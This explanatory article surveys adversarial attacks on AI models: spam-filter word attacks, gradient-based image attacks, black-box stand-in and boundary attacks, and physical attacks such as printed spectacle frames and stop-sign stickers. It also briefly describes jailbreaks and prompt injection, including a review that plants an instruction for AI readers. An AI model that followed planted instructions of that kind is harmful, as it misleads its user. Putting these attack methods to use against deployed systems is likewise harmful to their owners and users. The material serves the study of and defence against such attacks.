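# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI models, and the contest between attackers and model owners

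## What does it mean to attack a deployed model?

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an input designed to make the model do something its owner tried to prevent. It may be a photograph with pixels altered slightly so that an image recogniser mislabels it, a virus rewritten so that a malware detector classes it as safe, a question phrased so that a chatbot gives help it normally refuses, or a line of text on a web page that an AI assistant reads and follows as an instruction. The owner is the company or other body that trains or runs the model and is responsible for its safeguards, which are all its measures against misuse. Owners fix the weaknesses they learn of and attackers look for others, and this contest has gone on for more than twenty years.

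*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of adversarial attacks from 2004, when research began on attacks against spam filters. It calls the 2014 date given in many papers a misconception. That was the year research on image recognition showed that neural networks misread pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Spam filters are also the easiest example for a newcomer, since the arithmetic of an early one can be done by hand.

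### How a model gets from input to answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers train it on labelled examples, which produces a set of numbers it uses to score any new input. If the score passes a cut-off, the input goes into one category, and otherwise into another.

The Bayesian spam filters of the 2000s classified messages by their words. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) explains that such a filter learns from samples of spam and legitimate mail ("ham") how strongly each word points to spam, then combines the words of a new message into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, "mortgage" might appear eight times as often in spam as in ham, and "free" four times as often, while "seminar", "footnote" and "regards" each appear four times as often in ham. If each doubling adds one point for spam or subtracts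 one for ham, and the filter blocks messages that score above zero, an advertisement containing the first two words scores 3 + 2 = 5 and goes to the spam folder. Adding the other three words at the bottom lowers the score to 5 − 6 = −1, so the message reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged. The usual method, naive Bayes, is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, regardless of where it appears in the message.

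A language model takes a stretch of text, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot is a language model that its owner has trained further to answer questions and to refuse some of them. The owner's instructions, the user's question and any document the user attaches all reach the model as one long text. Markers may separate the parts, but the model's tendency to follow the owner's instructions over a stranger's comes from training, which can fail.

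A model is deployed once people other than its developers can use it. Strangers can then query it as often as the owner allows and study the replies. It usually also connects to other software, such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment system, so a wrong output can cause a wrong action. An owner who runs the model on its own computers can respond by watching for suspicious use, closing accounts and installing a fix overnight. Owners who publish a model's files for download lose most of this control.

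### Evasion attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a deployed model and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a spammer might paste a paragraph from a gardening newsletter under an advertisement so that a spam filter lets it through. The altered message is an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed to make a model make a mistake.

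A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to do something its owner meant it to refuse. For example, an owner might train a homework tutor to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil who gets a full solution by asking the tutor to correct an imaginary classmate's blank worksheet has jailbroken it.

In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a diner might ask an AI assistant to compare restaurant reviews, one of which contains an instruction for AI readers to rank that restaurant first. If the assistant obeys, it misleads the diner. The user is the victim here, whereas the pupil with the homework tutor was the attacker.

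Jailbreaks and prompt injections both act through the model's input, so they would strictly count as evasion, but people mostly use that word for attacks on classifiers. These attacks all differ from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and from extraction, in which an attacker copies the model or recovers its training data.

### The threat model

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it, so security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. Biggio and Roli build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to alter the data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) also assigns the attacker a penalty for each alteration. These four factors vary considerably from one attacker to another.

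| | A spammer | A person seeking forbidden help from a chatbot | A criminal planting text on a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they want? | Delivery of an advertisement that still sells the product | A usable answer that the owner meant the model to refuse | An action by someone else's assistant, such as forwarding private email |
| What do they know? | That filters score words, and perhaps which filter the target uses | The model's replies, plus whatever techniques others have published | That assistants may read the page, but often not which model or for what task |
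| What can they change? | The wording, layout and links of the message | Every word of their own requests, but not the owner's instructions | The text of the page, but not the user's request |
| What can they spend? | Very little per message, over a great many messages | Some evenings, a subscription fee and any accounts the owner has not yet closed | The cost of running a page, and time to wait for visitors |

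An attacker's goal limits how much they can change an input. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not rewrite an email so much that it no longer helps to sell anything. Similarly, a person who disguises a forbidden question too heavily may get an answer to a different question.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and calculate which small changes to the input will affect its score the most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Biggio and Roli treat the white-box case as a worst-case test that gives an upper bound on the damage. They also caution that "black-box" doesn't mean the attacker knows nothing. Someone attacking an animal recogniser, for example, knows that its training data were pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. An attacker can often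 collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the attack against that. The attack may then also work on the real target, which researchers call transfer.

Attackers also want to know whether an attempt worked, which can be hard to find out. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, describe two ways spammers can try. They can open an account inside the target organisation and test messages on its filter, or they can embed a "web bug", a remote item that signals when the message is opened. The signal does not prove that a person opened the message or that the filter had not marked it as spam. Someone attacking a chatbot can see the result directly, because the answer or refusal appears on the screen.

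Much of the contest also depends on money and effort. Wittel and Wu expect spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seems larger than the work, so an organisation whose staff all share one filter is a better target than one person who has trained their own. Chatbot owners can likewise make an attack more work by stacking several safeguards, so that an attacker has to get through each of them.

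### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated test or the share of attacked tasks on which an attack succeeds under that test. The two rates can differ greatly for the same events.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot five forbidden questions, each in 20 different wordings. Six of the 100 attempts succeed: three on one question, two on another and one on a third. The success rate is 6% per attempt but 60% per task, because at least one wording worked for three of the five questions. Both figures are accurate, so the model's owner may prefer to quote the 6% and a critic the 60%.

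The ability to retry matters even more. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% chance per try, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding within 10 tries, just over 50% within 35, and about 87% within 100. A safeguard that stops 98% of attempts may therefore do little against an attacker who can keep trying for a few hours.

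Real tries are seldom independent, though. A filter that always gives the same message the same score will block the hundredth copy just as it blocked the first. An average of 2% could also mean that two questions in every hundred always get through and the others never do, so repeating them doesn't help. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, should do better than the formula predicts. An owner who closes accounts after a few suspicious requests keeps k small. The result also depends on the stated test for success, because if a chatbot complies but its answer is wrong, some testers will record a success and others a failure.

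### Spam filters and the first contest

Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that in August 2003 his Bayesian filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam, a year after he proposed the approach in an essay. He thought spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. They were trying both, but neither was working yet.

One reason was that the spammers were guessing which words a particular filter associated with legitimate mail, and words drawn at random from a dictionary were unlikely to be among them. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), random padding even made filtering more accurate.

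At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how an attacker could use machine learning, instead of guessing, to find words that get spam past a learning filter. He sent the filter many copies of one spam, each with different added words, and trained a second learning filter to tell the copies that got through from those that didn't. Because these filters sort messages by their words, the second one produced a list of words that would get a spam past the first. Wittel and Wu thought the method took too much work to use against one person but might be worthwhile against a large group sharing a filter.

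A member of a Python programming mailing list soon remarked that Graham-Cumming need not have sent himself 10,000 emails, because his public web pages and posts would have supplied suitable words. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this and it worked less well, but that around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were "pure ham" to his filter. He attributed the filter's weakness to its naive method, which counts a good word wherever it appears.

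How well adding words to spam worked depended heavily on the filter. Wittel and Wu took one short spam, padded it with 10 to 400 words, made 1,000 variants at each length and ran them through two filters. CRM114 let none through, while SpamBayes classed 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate with 100 common English words added, and all 1,000 with 200. Random dictionary words were less effective. No variants passed with 100 of them and 858 passed with 400, which was still more than Wittel and Wu had expected from Graham-Cumming's results. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little, as 735 variants with 100 common words still passed. The experiment used a single spam and two filters, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger one, but it suggests that an attack's success rate against one system may be a poor guide to its success against another.

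Lowd and Meek gave the technique its lasting name in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. In their "passive" attacks, the attacker chose words without feedback from the filter. Their "active" attacks used that feedback and were very effective, according to Virus Bulletin.

Dalvi and colleagues asked what a filter could do if its designer expected all this. They modelled the contest as a game between spammer and designer, each with costs and rewards. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring a message under the cut-off, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered spam is worth. The designer knows this, so when a message looks innocent, the adversary-aware classifier works out which spams a spammer could have turned into that exact message and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. A message becomes suspicious if it only just passes,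 and passes because of words a spammer would choose.

They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. A delivered spam earned the spammer 20 units and each added word cost one, so 20 words were the most worth adding. With wrongly blocking a legitimate message set at ten times the cost of missing a spam, the results were stark:

- Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spams when nobody had tampered with them, and all 481 after the spammer added words.
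- The adversary-aware classifier missed 93 of the tampered spams, and produced no false positives (harmless messages blocked by mistake), against two for naive Bayes.
- When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware classifier 164.

In the word-adding game, the attack gained the spammer nothing once the defender had planned for it. But the game's assumptions favour the defender. Each side knows the other's costs exactly, and the spammer still believes the filter is an ordinary one, so it never makes an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

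Dalvi and colleagues let the game run for further rounds, in which the spammer studied the newest filter's decisions each time but still modelled it as naive Bayes. In the word-adding version, the two sides never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round filled the next round's spam and stopped helping the spammer, who dropped them. They then came to look innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The paper states a theorem, with the proof omitted for lack of space, that a stable pair of strategies always exists in a restricted version of the game, where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Finding that pair would require exact probabilities for every possible message, which neither side has in practice.

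In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that nobody outside the company has perfect knowledge of its filter. They asked how much an attacker needs to find out, and gave efficient procedures for learning enough about simple classifiers that add up scores to attack them.

Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where word filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from pictures, spammers blurred the pictures with random noise, and defenders then trained classifiers on the look of the images. A model of spam that allowed only added words or synonyms could not represent this tactic. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had sunk into a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors, which he and his colleagues thought they had escaped by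 adopting filters that learn. Biggio and Roli advise designers to simulate attacks before release instead of waiting for the next trick, although this can only cover the attacks a designer thinks of.

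## How can a tiny change to an input fool a classifier?

Graham-Cumming needed thousands of test emails to find words that got spam past a filter, because his only information was which emails arrived. A white-box attacker can calculate the useful changes instead. In 2013 two groups of researchers published ways to do this, one for malicious files and the other for photographs.

### Two discoveries in 2013

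In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malware in PDF documents. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file and turned the counts into a score, with a high score indicating malware. The researchers computed the score's gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each count changes. They then adjusted the counts step by step in the direction that lowered the score fastest. They could only add keywords, because deleting parts of a PDF can corrupt it.

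Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to fool a linear classifier, which multiplies each keyword count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient of such a score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding whichever keyword made the file look most legitimate. Neural networks were harder to fool at first, because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files and the gradient gave no useful direction. The attack worked much better on them once Biggio and colleagues also moved each file towards the keyword counts of known legitimate files.

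Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make an image recogniser give a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were so small that people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" after labelling the originals correctly.

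The changes looked like noise, but random noise did far less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, a network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. The researchers guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, too improbable to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that nearly every image has one close by.

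### The attacker's problem

Write x for the list of numbers that make up an input and y for its correct label. The loss L(x, y) measures how wrong the model's answer is. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large, by finding a change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + d, y), with every d_i between −e and +e.

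The limit e is the most that any single input value may change. The result must also be a valid input, so no pixel can become darker than black or lighter than white. Some researchers limit the total size of the change instead. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it.

A linear score shows why a very small e can be enough. Suppose a model computes w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n and accepts the correct label if the total is above zero. Changing the input by d adds w_1·d_1 + … + w_n·d_n to the score. To lower the score the most, the attacker subtracts e from each value with a positive weight and adds e to each value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by e times the absolute value of its weight, so the total drop is e times the sum of the absolute weights.

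A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Image files usually store each value in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. If the absolute weights average 0.01, they sum to about 1,505, and changing every value by one level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1,505/255, or about 5.9. An image the model classed correctly with a margin of 4 now scores −1.9 and is misclassified.

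Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and the attacker moved each value up or down at random, the typical shift would be only about 0.015. The largest possible shift also depends on the number of inputs. With the same average weight, it would be about 0.03 for an image of 784 pixels.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. A network's score isn't linear, but close to any one image its gradient serves as a list of weights. Their fast gradient sign method sets

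d = e · sign(gradient of L with respect to x),

so every input value moves by e in whichever direction raises the loss. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the procedure developers already use in training, and one run of it is enough to build an attack.

For a linear classifier, the method finds the worst possible change exactly. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after the attack, with e at 0.25. That is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is plainly visible, though the digits remain easy to read. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On a colour photograph, a change of about one brightness level was enough to make GoogLeNet, a much larger network, give a wrong label.

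The method assumes that the slope at the original image holds all the way to the edge of the allowed range, so it can overshoot on a curved surface. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an error rate that stayed around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the allowed change e increased from 2 to 32 levels.

### Many small steps, and the smallest change

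Projected gradient descent deals with the overshoot by measuring the slope again and again:

1. Compute the gradient at the current version of the image.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge.
4. Repeat, often dozens of times.

If a pixel starts at level 100 and e is 8 levels, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a step that takes it to 109 is cut back to 108. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors already limited changes in this way. The method became a standard test after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it to produce worst-case examples for training networks to resist attack. The loss may have many separate peaks, and the search may stop at a low one, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change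 exists.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the gradient sign method was built for speed and does not look for the smallest change. Their own attack does. It minimises

size of d + c · penalty(x + d),

where the penalty falls to its minimum once the wrong label's score is ahead of all the others. If c is too small, the search keeps the change tiny and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack works but alters the image more than it needs to. The attacker therefore tries different values of c and keeps the smallest successful change. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar trade-off, with an older search procedure.

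Projected gradient descent measures how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed limit, for example the share of test images the attacker can get mislabelled by changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead measures how much each image has to change before the classifier mislabels it.

### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Researchers understand how these attacks work but still disagree about why trained networks are vulnerable to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Developers build networks largely from linear pieces because those are easy to train, so thousands of tiny changes to an input add up in a network much as they do in a linear score.

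This explains why a single step that takes little computation works, why random noise is weak, and why plain linear classifiers are vulnerable, which theories about the complexity of deep networks could not explain. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets by moving one image steadily further along the attack direction. The wrong labels covered long unbroken stretches of the line, so the pocket theory was wrong at least in that case. They also tried a strongly non-linear model, which responds only to inputs near a learned template. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

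This explanation is incomplete. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples lie where a network is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. The arithmetic also shows only what happens if a model gives some weight to details that people can't see, but not why training would produce such weights.

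### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues suggest that those details help predict the label. A developer trains a classifier only to get labels right, so it will use any pattern that helps. It has no built-in reason to favor ears or a tail over a faint texture that goes with the same label.

Ilyas and colleagues define useful and robustly useful features for a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it averages zero. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to point towards the correct label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input, within the allowed limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. For example, a faint texture might have an average of 0.3. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes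 −0.2 and the texture tends to point towards the wrong label. They call such a feature useful but non-robust.

To test whether networks learn from such features, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, picked another label such as "cat", and altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classed it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

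In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they gave every class the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs, for instance, had the same wrong label. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals.

| Training images | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
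| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned only what people see would have labelled every test photograph as the next class and got nearly all of them wrong. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

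In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network relied on, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under a mild attack, the new network labelled 48.2% of test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data. It would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

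The paper acknowledges two qualifications. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from visible features that leaked through. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so non-robust features can't be the only cause. "Patterns that people do not use" may also be too strong a description. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, and did well above chance on most of the images. People may notice some of these patterns without relying on them to recognise objects.

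### Overlapping features inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store the features they learn. In their account, a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but many more if they overlap slightly, an arrangement researchers call superposition. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are active at once.

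An attacker can activate many slightly overlapping features at once. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.01. Raising each of them by 0.1 makes the target appear to rise by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the image corresponds to it. Small effects add up here just as they do in the linear score, and this can happen again at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlapping features make a network easier to attack, using toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. They controlled the overlap by changing how often each feature occurred. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, though they temporarily became more resistant when features paired up in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist attack also reduced the overlap.

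They then examined ResNet18, an ordinary image network, using a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features. In the network's last stage, normal photographs activated 126 features on average, and images altered by the gradient sign method activated 128. Projected gradient descent raised the count to 351, which fits the idea that a many-step attack makes more use of the overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 that differed in robustness, and the more robust ones seemed to have less overlap between their features. They had to estimate the overlap indirectly, and nobody has a way to change it in a real network to see whether robustness follows. If Gorton and Lewis are right, making a network more robust means it can store fewer features, because the features have to overlap less.

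### Is some error unavoidable?

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose the input is a row of coin tosses and the classifier outputs whether heads or tails came up more often. With 100 coins, the number of heads is typically about 5 away from half, so an attacker can change the answer by turning over roughly 5% of the coins. With 10,000 coins it takes about 0.5%, and with a million about 0.05%. A better classifier wouldn't help, because no rule that divides the possible rows into two equal groups keeps the groups further apart. Mathematicians call results of this kind isoperimetric inequalities.

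Small changes could fool any classifier if photographs were distributed like sequences of coin tosses, but real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that a limit of this kind on robustness can't fully explain the fragility seen in practice, because researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard image sets.

Convolutional networks are a common design for image recognition. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the theory to convolutional networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the broader claim in its title. A network with random weights hasn't learned any patterns from data, so learned patterns can't be the source of its weakness. It is less clear how much this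 explains about trained networks.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied, for each class, the region of all possible images to which a trained network gives that label with over 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied.

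CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. The region of inputs that an ordinary network assigned to a single class extended in about 3,060 directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Because each region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image lies close to the region of every wrong class. Most of the images sampled from these regions looked like noise to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014, when a digit-reading network classified 98% of pure noise images as digits.

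Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had class regions that had fewer dimensions and lay further from random images. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, far above 10. In those networks, a few samples from the smallest regions looked like horses, dogs or deer.

This is a correlation, and the method may exaggerate it. All the samples begin as random noise, which varies in every direction. If a fragile network becomes confident after only a small change to the noise, its samples will stay almost as varied as the noise they came from. The high dimension and the short distance may then partly measure the same weakness. The result still usefully describes how far even the best networks are from human perception, but it doesn't show whether the large regions come from superposition, from non-robust features or from something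 else.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

The main objection to this research is that real attackers seldom need an invisible change. An attacker sending a malicious PDF doesn't care whether it resembles the original file, as long as it opens and the attack inside still runs. Biggio and colleagues chose their limits accordingly, allowing up to 50 added keywords but no deletions. They also advised going well past the classifier's cut-off instead of stopping at the smallest change that works, because an owner can move the cut-off slightly and catch a file that only just passes.

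Tiny changes remain a convenient test. If a person can't see any difference between two images, the correct label is the same for both, so any new mistake is a model error. A high error rate under such an attack is good evidence of a weakness.

A low error rate under attack is only weak evidence of safety, because a network that withstands changes of 8 levels per pixel value may fail at 16, or when someone covers part of the object. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual attacks to produce images that differed greatly from the originals but still received the same label. They concluded that adversarial examples are spread widely across the possible inputs. Testing a defence only on images close to real photographs therefore misses the examples that lie farther away.

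The limit e has even less meaning for a chatbot, because a forbidden request has no original text that it must resemble.

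## How do attackers fool a system they cannot look inside?

Gradient attacks need a model's weights, which most owners keep private. A customer of an online image-recognition service typically sends a picture and gets back a label, sometimes with a confidence score. An attacker with only this access can still train a similar model and attack that, or send the target many altered inputs and use its answers to guide the attack.

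### Attacking a stand-in

For an attack to transfer, the substitute model, or stand-in, has to behave much like the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, produced a suitable stand-in by training it on the target's own answers. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the method ran as follows:

1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
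2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the stand-in on these images and labels.
4. Make a new version of each image by moving its pixels a small step in the direction to which the stand-in's answer is most sensitive.
5. Get the target's labels for the new images, add them to the collection and train again.

The fourth step adds new images that help the stand-in learn where the target switches from one label to another. Random noise did not work, because it looks nothing like the images the target normally handles. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images grow to 6,400 after six rounds.

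Papernot and colleagues tested this on a model they had not designed. MetaMind, a company that offered machine learning online, automatically trained a digit classifier for them on 50,000 images and let them see only the labels the classifier assigned. It was about 95% accurate. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and, starting from these, built a stand-in using 6,400 queries to the classifier. The stand-in labeled only 67% of test digits correctly, but when the researchers used the fast gradient sign method on it to alter digits, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of the altered digits wrong. With a stand-in that started from 150 standard test images, the figure was 84.24%.

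Classifiers trained by Amazon and Google did no better. After only 800 queries, attacks built on a simple linear stand-in fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. A version of the method that limited how fast the stand-in's training set grew fooled Google's classifier 97.72% of the time after 2,000 queries.

The stand-in can be a different kind of model from the target. Amazon's classifier turned out to be linear, yet attacks built on a neural network worked against it too. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same kind of transfer between different learning methods. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' suggestion that models trained on similar data pick up similar patterns.

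These were easy targets, however. Digits vary much less than photographs, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The services had also trained the classifiers on data that the researchers supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes these classifiers from its own target, Google's Cloud Vision, a ready-made product trained on Google's data.

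Transfer can also fail. In a local test, Papernot and colleagues trained a target on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. Digits altered by that amount still fooled the stand-in 93.55% of the time, but fooled the target only 1.31% of the time.

### Searching with scores or decisions

An attacker does not need a stand-in model if the target reports confidence scores. Suppose a service reports 90% confidence that a picture shows a cat, and brightening one pixel slightly lowers this to 89.9%. The attacker then knows that brightening that pixel helps the attack. Repeating the test for other pixels gives an estimate of the gradient. Testing each pixel's red, green and blue values separately in a 224 by 224 image would take over 150,000 queries for a single gradient, so an attacker would want to test many values together.

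If the service reports only its decision, the attacker sees "cat" whether the model's confidence is 90% or 89.9%. The attacker learns nothing from a small change unless the picture lies at the boundary where the label switches. Even there, the attacker learns only which side the picture is on, not how far it is from the boundary. This is why attacks that use decisions alone need so many more queries.

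Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got round the problem by starting on the wrong side of the boundary. Their boundary attack begins with an image that the model already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original picture. At each step it does two things:

- It tries a random sideways move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and checks that the label is still wrong.
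- If so, it tries a small move towards the original, and keeps it only if the label stays wrong.

The attack adjusts the length of its moves during the search. Any short stretch of the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways moves should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the moves are too long. The search ends when it can get no closer to the original input.

In one example, the attack started with a photograph of a dalmatian and altered it to look more and more like a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen only a cat, but the model still labelled the image a dalmatian.

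Finding the smallest possible change took far longer. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the boundary attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack ran the network forwards 16,000 times and computed as many gradients. The final changes were about as small as those from the gradient attacks, so an attacker could make up for missing information with more queries. An attacker who only needed a change that people would barely notice could stop much earlier.

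Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top label each model returned. These were harder to fool than the research networks. A few of the image changes were as small as before, but most were roughly 100 to 300 times larger per pixel value, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

Later work reduced the number of queries. Many decision-based attacks compare two directions by locating the boundary precisely along each. *ADBA* (2024) points out that this precision is unnecessary. If a change of a given size fools the model in one direction but not the other, the attacker already knows which direction is better.

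An owner may notice someone sending a million nearly identical pictures. At ten queries a second, sending 1.2 million would take about 33 hours. Papernot and colleagues warn that an attacker could split the queries among several accounts, which would make them harder to spot. A stand-in can also help the attacker avoid notice, because once it is trained, each new attack may need only one query to the target.

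### Spectacles and stop signs

Attackers have less control over the input when they must fool a camera than when they can send an image file and set every pixel themselves. They can alter only the scene in front of the camera, and changes in light, angle and distance can stop a calculated pattern from working.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried to fool face recognition with printed spectacle frames. They confined the pattern to the frames so that a bystander would see only a person in unusual glasses. Three of the researchers wore them, and each was misidentified as somebody else at least 80% of the time. Passing as a particular person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

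Three wearers are too few to show how well this would work for other people. The main tests were also white-box, on networks the researchers had themselves trained to recognise either 10 or 143 people. The paper does describe a successful impersonation against a commercial system whose internals the researchers did not know.

Road signs are harder, because a car's camera sees them from constantly changing positions. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) looked for one pattern that would work from all of them. They photographed signs at various distances and angles, varied the brightness and cropping by computer, and searched for the pattern that minimised

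size of the change + colours a printer can't reproduce + average loss for the chosen wrong label,

with the average taken over the whole set of pictures. They confined the pattern to a few black and white patches that looked like graffiti.

Researchers put adversarial stickers on a real stop sign and tested them on a classifier of American road signs. The classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled while driving towards it. Stickers designed for a second classifier fooled it from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Taking a majority vote over several frames doesn't protect a car when most of them are misread.

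Here too, the researchers had built the classifiers themselves and knew the weights. They filmed with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 mph along a straight road, and the footage was not used to control the car. They also cropped each picture by hand to match the ones they had used to design the stickers. With rougher random crops, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other.

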